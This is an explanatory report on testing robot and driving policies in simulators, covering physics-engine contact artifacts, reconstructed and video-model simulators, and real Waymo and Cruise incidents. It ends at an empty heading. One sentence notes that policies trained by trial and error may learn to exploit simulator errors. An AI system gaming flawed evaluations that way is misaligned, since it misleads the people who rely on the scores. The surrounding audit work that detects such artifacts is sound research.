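RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, tests a policy on a scene only if a scripted demonstration succeeds there first. The script uses the objects' exact positions. In one evaluation with 2,060 scored episodes, the benchmark skipped scenes 968 times. On a task of putting an object in a cabinet, it skipped 272 scenes to get 40 scored episodes. This check removes impossible scenes, but it also removes possible ones that are too hard for the script. An out-of-distribution benchmark that used it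 could lose many of its most useful scenarios.

### How physics engines approximate contact

Some of RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations failed because of the physics engine, the part of a simulator that calculates forces and motion. For rigid objects, an ideal engine would satisfy three laws, which *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) uses to compare simulators. Let φ be the gap between two objects and λ_N the force pushing them apart. The Signorini condition is

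φ ≥ 0, λ_N ≥ 0, φλ_N = 0.

Objects can't overlap, they can push but not pull, and they push only when they touch. Coulomb's law limits the friction force λ_T to

‖λ_T‖ ≤ μλ_N,

where μ is the coefficient of friction. The maximum dissipation principle adds that friction acts in the direction that removes the most energy, so it opposes sliding.

Solving all three exactly for many contacts is slow, and engines relax different ones. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), PhysX and Bullet are among the engines that replace the circular limit on friction with a polygon, which makes friction stronger in some directions than others. If the polygon is a square whose corners lie on the circle, friction midway between two corners reaches only 1/√2, or about 71%, of the circular limit. A mug on a tilted tray might then slide in one direction but not another.

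MuJoCo, the engine behind LIBERO, relaxes the Signorini condition, which says that objects cannot overlap and that contact forces act only when they touch. As a result, an object resting on a table sinks into it slightly, and a contact force can act on a sliding object before it touches anything. In the related cone complementarity model, this early force begins at a distance of about Δt·μ·‖c_T‖, where Δt is the time step, μ the friction coefficient and c_T the sliding velocity. With a step of 4 milliseconds, μ = 0.5 and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, the distance is 1 millimetre. An error of that size hardly matters for a box on a table, but errors can be larger. When researchers dropped a simulated Atlas humanoid in MuJoCo, it overlapped the floor by tens of millimetres.

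Physics engines accept some errors in exchange for speed and stability. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) notes that PhysX and Bullet were developed mainly for games and animation, where motion has to look plausible. According to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021), Bullet's solver may also reach its iteration limit and stop before it converges.

Simulated objects can fly apart when a physics engine corrects an overlap between them too quickly. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* for PhysX describes this under "Overlapping objects explode". The engine tries to remove the whole overlap in one time step, and removing 20 millimetres in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5 metres per second. The guide recommends limiting how fast the engine may separate objects.

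These errors, called contact artifacts, can make a good policy fail or a bad one succeed. A policy trained by trial and error in simulation may even learn to exploit them. *Physical AI* lists overlaps, false impulses and contacts that stick when they should slide among these exploitable errors.

### An audit of contact artifacts

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often simulator artifacts decide the outcome of benchmark episodes. In one RoboTwin episode, the policy LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

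The tool SimuGuard records every object's motion and contacts at every physics step. It looks for an object that has just touched something, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step. It then discards cases where the robot pushed a container with the object inside, and cases that gravity explains. To check for gravity, it compares the object's speed with √(2gΔz), the speed gained in a free fall of height Δz. Five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can task physically implausible, and none of 20 unflagged clips chosen to be difficult.

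SimuGuard can also replay an episode exactly and change one physics setting partway through. This helped Zhou and colleagues find the cause, a fixed threshold in the version of PhysX that RoboTwin uses. While calculating the distance between two objects, the engine treated a triangle with corners a, b and c as too thin to use if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres already falls below this limit, as do small pieces of a basket's wall. The engine could then report a deep overlap between pieces that were actually about 15 millimetres apart. The median false overlap was 21.5 millimetres, and removing it in one step takes about 5.4 metres per second. A later version of PhysX lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, but RoboTwin still used the old one.

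#### Effects on the scores

The artifacts were concentrated in five tasks with thin-walled containers. Of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on these tasks, 40 contained an artifact. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded actions while limiting how fast the engine could separate the ejected object from what it touched, 21 of those 40 failures became successes. But 10 of the 19 successes that had contained an artifact became failures. In some of the original episodes, the can had been thrown out of the basket and landed back in it.

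These corrections raised the success rate from 83.1% to 87.3%. Repairing the engine and running new episodes is a better test, because a replay can't show what the policy would have done had it seen the can behave normally. With the smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 in the original engine, and no episode contained an artifact. Another policy, HyVLA, improved from 269 to 290 successes out of 300.

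HyVLA had originally led the other policy by 90.0% to 83.1% on the five tasks, but in the repaired engine their scores were too close to tell which was better. The artifacts had also affected RoboTwin's solvability check. Of the 22 scenes it skipped on the can task, 16 contained an artifact, and 13 of the scripted demonstrations passed once the separation speed was limited.

When a speed limit of 1 metre per second was left on throughout each episode, LingBot-VA's success rate on another basket task fell from 90% to 50%.

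#### How far the problem extends

The audit doesn't show that simulated scores are wrong in general. On 39 other RoboTwin tasks, the repair made no real difference (719 versus 721 successes out of 780). SimuGuard flagged only 2 of 400 episodes in LIBERO and 5 of 300 in RoboCasa, which both use MuJoCo. LIBERO has a different fault: objects are partly inside the floor or table in 650 of its 2,000 stored starting states. MuJoCo pushes them out before the policy acts, and π0.5 did about as well from these states as from the others.

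Simulation artifacts are more likely to distort results in benchmarks that keep introducing new objects. A designer might measure a generalization gap by replacing a solid tray with a thin-walled basket. If a policy's true success rate is 98% with both, but the physics engine throws enough objects out of the basket to lower the policy's score there to 89%, the benchmark will report a 9-point gap caused entirely by the simulator. Pairing scenarios doesn't prevent this, because the error occurs in only one of the two.

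### The cost of a robot that already works

Even with perfect physics, a shift has little measurable effect on a policy that already does badly, as with TCP on Fail2Drive. On RoboDojo, another benchmark in the audit, eight policies each attempted 360 episodes. The best succeeded in 39.7%, the second best in 19.4%, and the worst, GR00T N1.7, in 1.3%, or about five episodes. A shift that halved the best policy's success rate would lower it by about 20 points. Halving GR00T N1.7's rate would remove only two or three successes, a difference that could easily be chance.

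Early failures can also prevent a policy from reaching the part of the scenario that changed. Suppose a robot has to open a cupboard, take out a mug and hang it on an unfamiliar rack. If it succeeds at each of the first two steps 60% of the time, it reaches the rack in only 36% of episodes. Researchers could start the robot with the mug already in its gripper, but they would no longer be testing the whole task.

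Training a policy to that standard requires data for the particular robot. NVIDIA gives the example of a laboratory with thousands of hours of recordings from one type of arm and almost none from a humanoid. The laboratory would have to collect more humanoid recordings or use someone else's policy before it could learn anything from the shifted scenarios.

Gerstenecker and colleagues avoided this work by testing existing models. They still had to run 4,200 episodes, with seven models each driving 200 routes three times. That is about 920 kilometres if every car finishes. Later groups can reuse the scenarios, as Ling and colleagues did for their driving model BLUE.

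Making a policy reliable also conflicts with keeping the test independent. The easiest way to get good scores in ordinary situations is to train in the simulator used for the test, but the policy may then learn patterns specific to that simulator, like the driving models that relied on CARLA's cones. Training on real recordings avoids this problem, but it led to much lower scores for RoboLab's policies.

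### What scenario languages and generators can change

Scenario languages make it easier to vary where things are and what they do. In Scenic, a designer can specify ranges instead of exact values, such as a car parked 10 to 20 metres ahead at an angle of 10 to 20 degrees to the kerb. CARLA's *Scenic* guide describes how one definition can produce many simulations, because each run draws a different scene. OpenSCENARIO is a standard format for describing road users, their actions and the events that trigger them, and CARLA's *ScenarioRunner* accepts it as an alternative to Python. In principle, a standard format lets different simulators run the same scenario, but CARLA has added support for OpenSCENARIO gradually, so some scenarios may need rewriting.

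Neither language can create objects or roads that the simulator lacks. A Scenic program can place a deer anywhere on a CARLA road, but only if someone has already made a 3D model of one. And as with the randomly generated shelves, new scenes aren't necessarily out-of-distribution.

Procedural generation, in which a program builds scenery from rules, can produce new maps. CARLA (2023) introduced experimental tools that generate maps and buildings. Its Digital Twin tool reads a real road network from OpenStreetMap and adds buildings and vegetation. Maierhofer and Althoff (2024) instead wrote a converter that brings maps from two other formats into CARLA, so that researchers can reuse existing road layouts. Both approaches can give a car unfamiliar junctions without anyone drawing them by hand. But the traffic rules, sensors and physics stay the same, and generated buildings can vary only within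 the program's rules.

Language models can choose the objects, arrange them and write the task, as they do for RoboLab. RoboLab also provides instructions that let a coding agent add tasks. The same task can then run with different robots. However, scenes can only contain objects from the library, and scenes assembled quickly can still have errors. Zhou and colleagues found a RoboLab scene in which a piece of fruit starts inside its plate.

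Coding agents may save more work on the parts of a scenario that are programs, such as agent behaviour, success checks and the rules of an expert driver. Fail2Drive had to extend its expert for new situations, and an agent could write such rules and test them in the simulator. But if one agent writes both the expert and the success check, the same misunderstanding could affect both and let an impossible or badly specified task pass. A person can reduce this risk by watching some of the expert's runs and testing the success check on episodes that should fail.

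These remedies largely leave the sensors and physics engine unchanged, but they add more scenes that no person has inspected. Zhou and colleagues recommend that benchmarks record the state at every physics step and report how many episodes contain an artifact. SimuGuard detects artifacts automatically, but fewer than a third of its flags on RoboLab and RoboDojo were real artifacts, so people still have to review the flagged episodes, even when generating the scenes takes only minutes.

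## Simulators made from recordings and learned video models

Recordings from real cars and robots contain the buildings, road surfaces and lighting that designers would otherwise have to model by hand. Researchers turn these recordings into simulators in two ways. Neural reconstruction fits a 3D scene to one recording, then renders it from wherever the robot goes. An action-conditioned world model learns from many recordings to predict the next images from the current ones and the robot's actions, usually without an explicit 3D scene.

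### From photographs to a closed loop

A reconstruction starts from a set of images and the camera's position for each one. In 3D Gaussian splatting, the scene consists of millions of soft-edged coloured blobs, each with a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, give the rule for drawing a pixel. The program lists the blobs along the line of sight, from nearest to farthest, and adds up their colours:

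C = Σ_i c_i α_i Π_{j<i} (1 − α_j).

Here c_i is the colour of blob i and α_i is its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that gets past the blobs in front. If a red blob with opacity 0.6 is in front of a grey one with opacity 0.5, red gets weight 0.6 and grey gets weight 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

To fit the scene, the program renders it from each recorded camera position, compares the result with the photograph taken there, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. After many rounds, it can render the scene from positions where no photograph was taken. An older method, the neural radiance field (NeRF), stores the scene in a neural network instead of blobs, but the fitting follows the same principle. Driving simulators fit moving vehicles separately from the background, so a designer can delete a car or put it in another lane.

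Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, describe what happens once a driving model takes control. The renderer produces camera images for the car's current position, and the model plans a path from them. A controller converts the path into a steering angle δ and an acceleration a. A vehicle model then moves the car according to

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = v tan δ / L, dv/dt = a,

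where x and y give the position, θ is the heading, v the speed and L the distance between the axles. The next images come from the new position. The pictures can look almost real, but the physics is simpler than in many hand-built simulators, with no friction, suspension or potholes.

### A crash test made from ordinary drives

Ljungbergh and colleagues used this loop to test driving models in situations too dangerous to stage on a road. They chose 14 recordings from nuScenes, each about 20 seconds long, and rearranged the vehicles to create three kinds of scenario modelled on the European consumer crash tests (Euro NCAP). Another vehicle is stationary in the car's lane, drives towards the car in that lane, or crosses from the side. If the car keeps its speed and steering, it will crash after about four seconds. The researchers ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the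 other vehicle's position, angle and speed.

They tested UniAD and VAD, two camera-based models that had scored well on nuScenes in open loop. Each ran with and without a correction step that moves the planned path away from places where the model expects other objects to be. They compared these with a simple rule that used the same models' detections and braked for anything less than two seconds ahead. The table shows how often each crashed.

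| Planner | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Crossing vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD, with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| VAD, no correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD, with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

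Braking can't prevent a crash with an oncoming vehicle, but it can make it less severe. The benchmark's score reflects this by giving 5 points for no collision and otherwise

4 × max(0, 1 − v_i/v_r),

where v_i is the impact speed and v_r the impact speed if the car had done nothing. The braking rule with UniAD's detections scored 1.80 against oncoming vehicles despite crashing every time, compared with 0.10 for UniAD without correction.

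Poor rendering could also have caused these crashes, so Ljungbergh and colleagues checked for it. In the scenarios, both models detected the other vehicle at least 83% of the time when it was 5 to 15 metres away. On the original drives, replacing the real images with rendered ones raised UniAD's average path error over three seconds from 1.16 to 1.24 metres, and VAD's from 1.01 to 1.16. The braking rule's low crash rate with stationary vehicles is even stronger evidence against this explanation, because the rule relied on detections from the same rendered images. The models had mostly detected the obstacle but still planned a path into it. These checks don't completely rule out a rendering effect, because the planners use internal features that rendering could distort without affecting the detections.

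Reconstruction also limits which shifts a designer can build. Ljungbergh and colleagues could only use vehicles that the recording showed closely enough and from the right angles. They left out pedestrians because their renderer couldn't handle bodies that bend. It also couldn't render rain accurately. Reconstruction is therefore well suited to putting familiar objects in unfamiliar places, but a designer who wanted an object missing from the recordings, such as Fail2Drive's crocodile, would still have to scan or model it.

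### Why images get worse off the recorded path

Many different 3D scenes can produce the same photograph. Suppose a camera 1.5 metres above the road photographs a lane marking 10 metres ahead. A white blob halfway along the line of sight, 75 centimetres above the road, would appear in the same place in the photograph. But if the camera moved 2 metres to the right, the blob would look like a marking 2 metres to the left of the true one. Other images from the same drive rule out many such errors. But images from a car driving straight ahead give little information about how the road would look from the side, and none about surfaces that were always hidden.

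Zhou and colleagues found that lane markings in earlier reconstructions became badly distorted when they moved the camera sideways. In HUGSIM, they required neighbouring patches of road to be nearly flat, and tested this on the road surface in four nuScenes recordings. No real photographs existed for the shifted positions, so they measured a statistical distance between the rendered images and real ones, which the flatness rule reduced from 0.249 to 0.196 (lower is better). The rule also slightly reduced pixel accuracy at the recorded positions, so a developer who checked only those positions would have chosen the version without it.

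Even with the rule, the distance was about five times as large at shifted positions as near the recorded path (0.196 against 0.039). Part of this difference is expected, because the road should look different when seen from the next lane. But Zhou and colleagues say HUGSIM has difficulty with views far from the recorded ones or very close to objects.

This is a serious weakness for a closed-loop test. The recorded path is usually one that a human drove safely, so a failing policy tends to leave it, and the images get worse just when the evaluator needs to know whether the policy can recover. Bad images can cause further steering errors, which take the car to places where the images are worse still. The simulator therefore adds to the compounding errors that the policy already makes on its own.

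HUGSIM's benchmark has more than 400 scenarios in over 70 reconstructed scenes. In the harder scenarios, another driver tries to hit the tested car. The simulator generates possible paths for the attacker and picks one that comes close to the tested car's predicted path without hitting anyone else. The attacking cars come from recordings of real cars from every side, because a normal drive shows most vehicles from only a few sides.

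### AlpaSim and its four-metre limit

AlpaSim, an open-source driving simulator from NVIDIA, uses reconstructions on a larger scale. *OPTED* (2026) used 1,669 of its scenes for training and 441 for evaluation. Because images are poor away from the recorded path, AlpaSim restricts where the car may go. According to *ARGUS* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026), the car must stay within 4 metres of the recorded path, which leaves room for about one lane change. A car that goes further fails the scenario even if it is driving safely, so the test can't show whether it would have recovered from 5 metres away.

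The limit can also cause scoring errors. AlpaSim is the basis of a 2026 competition whose main track uses private scenarios from nine countries. According to NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the organisers found that some cars had been wrongly failed for leaving the corridor. They corrected the fault in October and rescored the existing entries.

The other cars in AlpaSim repeat their recorded movements, and Yin and colleagues showed that this can greatly affect a policy's score. They trained a policy by self-play, with copies of it driving all the road users in a simulator, and it scored 61.1 out of 100 on AlpaSim's main track. After further training, mostly among recorded traffic, that added less than 1% to the number of steps, its score rose to 89.3, while its score on HUGSIM fell from 75.7 to 71.2. All these tests used simple flat-coloured views instead of reconstructed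 images, so image quality can't explain the changes. Yin and colleagues attribute the low first score partly to recorded cars hitting the cautious policy from behind, a problem that nuPlan's recorded traffic also has. AlpaSim also includes highway drives at higher speeds than the policy encountered in self-play.

To make the policy work with cameras, Yin and colleagues trained a new image encoder on about 25 hours of reconstructed views produced by AlpaSim. The resulting model, ARGUS, scored 84.2 on the main track, compared with 78.4 for the best of the other camera-based planners they evaluated. Training on AlpaSim's images might have given ARGUS an advantage, but it also led on HUGSIM, whose images it had not trained on, with 53.6 against 36.1. Yin and colleagues have not yet tested it on a deployed car's cameras.

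Newer tools make reconstruction much faster. *Instant NuRec* (2026) builds a scene in a single pass through a neural network instead of fitting each scene separately. Its developers ran five policy configurations in AlpaSim with both kinds of reconstruction and got the same ranking. This supports using the faster method, but comparing the two in simulation can't show that either predicts driving on real roads.

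### Reconstructing a room for a robot arm

A simulator for a robot arm needs solid objects as well as images, because the arm touches the scene. In *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a user films a room for two to five minutes, and a program fits flat Gaussian disks to the video and derives a solid surface from them. The physics engine uses the surface to calculate contacts, and the disks provide the images. Separate disks represent each section of the arm and move with its joints. A generative model turns a few photographs of each loose object into a complete 3D shape, including the sides not photographed. The user then arranges the scene and writes a success check. The whole process takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time, and usually less than an hour in total.

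When the policy moves the arm, the physics engine computes how the objects it pushes or lifts move, and the renderer draws new images for the cameras, including the wrist camera. Jain and colleagues compared six real scenes with simulated copies, running each policy 20 times in the real scene and 50 times in the copy. Real and simulated scores had an average correlation of 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. Nearly all of these policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

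These correlations depended on extra training, without which the simulated scores weren't accurate enough to rank the policies. Jain and colleagues ran an experiment that combined real movement with simulated images, and traced most of the problem to the images. Missing shadows and slight differences in lighting were enough to affect the policies. They briefly trained each policy on a mixture of its original data and about 350 simulated demonstrations, from 15 scenes that shared no objects with the test. This lets a benchmark introduce new rooms and objects without also introducing an unfamiliar style of image. However, evaluators then test a slightly different policy from the one its developers built, and too much of this training made the predictions worse.

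PolaRiS still relies on a conventional physics engine, with mostly default contact settings and user-estimated masses. Its test tasks involved only rigid objects, and Jain and colleagues say it doesn't entirely replace tests on real robots.

### Using Google's Veo to test a robot

A world model can also do without the physics engine. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings. Given the current camera images and a sequence of robot poses, the resulting model generates the images that should follow. It generates the views from the robot's four cameras as tiles of one picture to help keep them consistent.

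To test a policy, the researchers give it and Veo the first image from each camera. The policy outputs a short series of movements, Veo generates what the cameras would record, and the policy uses those images to output its next movements. After eight seconds, a person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

Choromanski and colleagues compared these predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. Under ordinary conditions, they tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks. Predicted and real success rates were strongly and linearly correlated, and Veo ranked the versions accurately, but the predicted rates were lower than the real ones. A developer could therefore use the results to choose between versions, but not to estimate how often one would succeed.

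#### Edited scenes

For shifted conditions, an image-editing model changed the first picture from the overhead camera, following a written description. A version of Veo then generated matching pictures for the other three cameras. Choromanski and colleagues made four kinds of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth in the background;
- a small soft toy as a distraction;
- a large soft toy as a distraction;
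- a new object that the robot had to handle, such as a toy jeep or a teacup.

They recreated the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could and tested five versions of the policy in them. For the best version, Veo correctly predicted that the soft toys would reduce success the least, the cloth more, and new objects the most. Across conditions, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but there were only a few conditions. The predicted success rates were again too low.

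Veo also predicted the relative performance of different versions of the policy under each change, and was most accurate for backgrounds and distractions. With new objects, all the versions did so badly that it was hard to tell them apart. In the generated videos, many of these failures seemed to happen because the policy went for a more familiar object, such as a banana when the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl. LIBERO-PRO and MESA had revealed the same kind of mistake in hand-built simulators.

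The team also generated dangerous scenes. In one, the simulated robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was near the block, and it touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. Both behaviours also occurred when the team repeated the scenes with real props. Veo can therefore predict real hazards, but two examples are too few to estimate how many it misses or how often it predicts one that isn't there.

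### Drift and invented outcomes

In one of Veo's failures, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 papers in *From Generation to Simulation* and consider such invented objects a problem for almost all generative models. Objects also vanish, shapes drift over long runs, contacts look physically wrong, and the same action can have different effects at different times. The researchers attribute these errors to the way a world model samples a future that resembles its training videos, whereas a physics engine calculates the next state from rules, if imperfectly.

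Each generated image also becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can build up. Suppose the model has a 2% chance each second of making an error that changes the outcome. The chance of at least one such error is then about 15% over eight seconds (1 − 0.98⁸) and about 70% over a minute. Choromanski and colleagues say they have not yet reached their goal of generating consistent video for a minute or more, so their method can't yet test most household chores from start to finish.

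Wang and colleagues compared world models with what a traditional simulator provides, whereas earlier surveys had mostly sorted them by architecture or application. Of the 163 papers that built a model, only six let users query the state or physical properties of objects during a run. Most of the models output only images or other sensor data, which makes a benchmark harder to run. LIBERO can check an object's exact position to decide whether a task succeeded, but a person had to judge Veo's videos. Without exact states, a benchmark also can't use a privileged expert to show that a scenario is solvable, or search a record of forces and speeds for errors.

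Researchers have also paid uneven attention to these problems. Controlling the generated scene was a main contribution of 62.5% of the 200 papers, compared with 25.5% for ways of evaluating the models and 17% for physics.

### When the scenario is new to the simulator too

A learned simulator may be least reliable in the unfamiliar scenarios that an out-of-distribution benchmark needs, because those scenarios may also fall outside the simulator's own training data. Choromanski and colleagues note that two earlier world models, Ctrl-World and WorldGym, gave useful predictions of real performance on tasks like those in the training data. But when Jain and colleagues used Ctrl-World on their more varied real-world scenes, it often hallucinated as the robot handled objects, and it ranked some policies in clearly the wrong order.

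A simulator that gets less accurate under a shift can inflate the generalization gap, just as faulty contact physics can. Comparing two policies in the same shifted scenes is safer. If the policies' true success rates with new objects are 60% and 50%, and the simulator turns 30% of each policy's successes into failures, the measured rates will be 42% and 35%, which keeps the policies in the right order.

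A simulator can even rank policies in the wrong order if its errors depend on what the policy does. In a reconstruction, a policy that swerves widely to avoid an obstacle gets worse images than one that stays near the recorded path. A world model may be more accurate for a gentle lift than for a push with many contacts. If its training videos show mostly successful grasps, it might generate a successful grasp even when the gripper was in the wrong place. Veo's predicted success rates were too low on average, which suggests that false successes weren't its main problem, though some may still have occurred.

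Developers have three main replies. The first is that broad pretraining makes the simulator's training distribution much wider than the policy's. Veo learned from a large, varied collection of videos before it learned from robot recordings, so its training data may include teacups even if the policy's data doesn't. Its success with cloths and soft toys supports this, as does the contrast with Ctrl-World. But the tests of the two models used different robots, tasks and policies, so they don't isolate the effect of pretraining. Also, even if Veo can render a teacup accurately, it may not correctly predict how one slips out of a gripper.

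Another approach is to edit only part of a real scene, so that most of the picture stays accurate. This worked well for backgrounds and distractions, which the robot mostly doesn't touch, but it is less convincing for new objects, where the outcome depends on contact. In driving, developers are combining the two kinds of simulator. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaces AlpaSim's reconstruction renderer with a world model. The world model doesn't need a recording from the exact place it shows, so cars could drive further from the original path, but the road it generates there may not match the real one.

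The most convincing reply is to check the predictions against real trials under the same shift, as Choromanski and colleagues did. Their checks support using Veo for short tabletop tasks with the kinds of change they tested, but not for liquids, cloth folding or a kitchen fire. Real trials of the most dangerous scenarios may be impossible, and checking every new shift on a real robot would remove much of the reason for having a simulator. A benchmark could instead recreate a random sample of its shifted scenarios with real objects and report, for each kind of shift, how well the simulator predicted the results.

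## Turning failures in deployment into test scenarios

Sinha and colleagues wanted benchmarks to reflect organic failures. Nobody anticipated most of these failures, so the place to look for them is in records of robots in ordinary use. The most useful records are of self-driving cars, because US companies have to report crashes and safety defects to regulators.

### Two collisions with one pickup truck

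On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backward-facing pickup truck. The tow truck was driving straight along the center turn lane, with the pickup angled partly into the lane to the right. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured no one. Waymo reported these details in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

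The explanation in Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), a blog post, is that the pickup and the tow truck pointed in persistently different directions, and this led the software to predict the pickup's motion wrongly. A simple model shows why the pickup was unusual. Let ψ be the angle between a towed vehicle and the tow truck's direction of travel, v the speed, L the distance from the hitch to the axle still on the road, and δ the angle at which that axle's wheels are turned. If the tow truck drives straight and the tyres don't slip,

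dψ/dt = −(v/L) × sin(ψ + δ)/cos δ.

With straight wheels (δ = 0), the towed vehicle swings into line, and only about 5% of a small starting angle is left after it has travelled three times L. But this pickup was facing backwards, so its front wheels, which steer, were on the road. They were turned, so the angle settles at −δ. If L is 3.5 metres and the wheels are turned by 20 degrees, the axle on the road runs 3.5 × sin 20°, or about 1.2 metres, to one side of the tow truck's line.

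A program that predicted the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck, or drive off in the direction it was pointing, would have been wrong at every moment. Waymo did not report which path its software had predicted, and its filing listed the cause as "not reported".

The case has the usual features of an organic failure. Tow trucks, turned wheels and shared turning lanes are ordinary, and only the combination was rare. The fault also spread through the autonomy stack, since a wrong prediction about the pickup led the car to follow a path that wasn't clear. The failure also depended on how Waymo had designed its software, because a cruder system that kept its distance from anything sticking into its lane, whatever it expected the object to do next, might have passed safely.

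By February 2024, Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver. In late 2025, NHTSA said the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, a situation that comes up once in 10 million miles would occur about every five weeks. An academic lab with one test car would probably never encounter it.

### From the incident to a scenario

To rebuild an event like this, engineers need a recording of what the car sensed, what each part of the stack produced, and which software was running. They may also need the map, since Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) defines the scope of a later recall by both software release and map version. The public documents on the pickup give the lanes and the point of contact but no speeds or angles, so outsiders can reconstruct the event only roughly.

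The next step is to find the cause. One method is to replay the recording and replace one component's output with the correct values. If the planner avoids the pickup when it is given the pickup's real motion, the error was in the prediction. If it still hits the pickup, the planner itself has a fault. Waymo began to install a fix nine days after the collisions, and by 12 January 2024 it had updated all 444 affected cars.

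Engineers then have to decide which features of the event matter. The street in Phoenix and the colour of the pickup probably don't. A good abstraction might be "a vehicle ahead takes up part of the robot's lane and keeps moving in a direction it isn't facing". "A slower vehicle ahead" would be too broad because it omits the feature that led to the fault, while specifying a pickup would exclude similar cases, such as a boat on a badly loaded trailer.

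Several quantities in the abstraction can vary, including the wheel angle, the overlap with the robot's lane, each vehicle's speed and the distance at which the pickup comes into view. Five values for each of these five quantities give 3,125 scenarios. Some will be impossible to survive, and a privileged expert can help identify them. Setting the wheel angle to zero gives an ordinary towed pickup, which can serve as the matched familiar scenario for measuring a generalization gap.

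Running these scenarios in closed loop is easier than usual because the tow truck never reacted to the Waymo cars, even after the first collision. A simulator can therefore replay the truck's movement without making the test unrealistic. However, the simulator has to move the pickup as a towed vehicle, since an ordinary simulated car moves roughly in the direction it faces.

A scenario is a faithful copy only if it reproduces the failure. The software from before the fix should hit the pickup, and the updated software should avoid it. If the old software also avoids it, the scenario is missing something that contributed to the collision. Only Waymo can run this check on its own cars, but the second collision suggests that the failure was probably repeatable. If the software hit such a pickup only one time in ten, two independent encounters would both end in a collision only one time in a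 hundred. This reasoning would not hold if other Waymo cars passed the pickup safely that day and nobody reported it.

A benchmark still has to hold out the finished scenarios. For Waymo, the towed pickup is now a regression test, which checks that an old fault hasn't returned. Other developers can read the filing and train on copies of the scenario. A benchmark could publish the pickup scenarios as examples and hold back related ones, such as a car sliding sideways on ice, which also moves in a direction it isn't facing.

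### Cruise's collision and Waymo's school buses

The Phoenix collisions ended at contact, but most of what could be learned from a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 came from what the car did afterwards. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision.

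A benchmark that ends each episode at the first impact can't test what the car does next. NeuroNCAP's score, for example, would be the same whether the car then stayed still or drove on. To cover the Cruise case, the episode has to continue after the impact, the simulator has to represent a person under a car, and the success check has to penalise movement after the crash.

Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 involved no collisions. Its cars had a feature that made them avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature began to fail after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that it was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus still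 had its stop arm out or its red lights flashing. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

A car without the priority feature couldn't have made this mistake, so a scenario that targeted the mechanism would be of little use for testing other companies' cars. It would also have missed a later failure in Austin. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

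The failure looked the same but had a different cause. A benchmark scenario should therefore specify the situation and the required behaviour, such as a bus with its stop arm out and a car that has to wait, but not how a system might fail. Reproducing the January failure would also require a human remote assistant in the test, because the assistant made the error.

Five other cars passed the same bus. If an open-loop benchmark had used one of their drivers as its expert, a model would have scored well by driving past too.

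On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had fixed the problem. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

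### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

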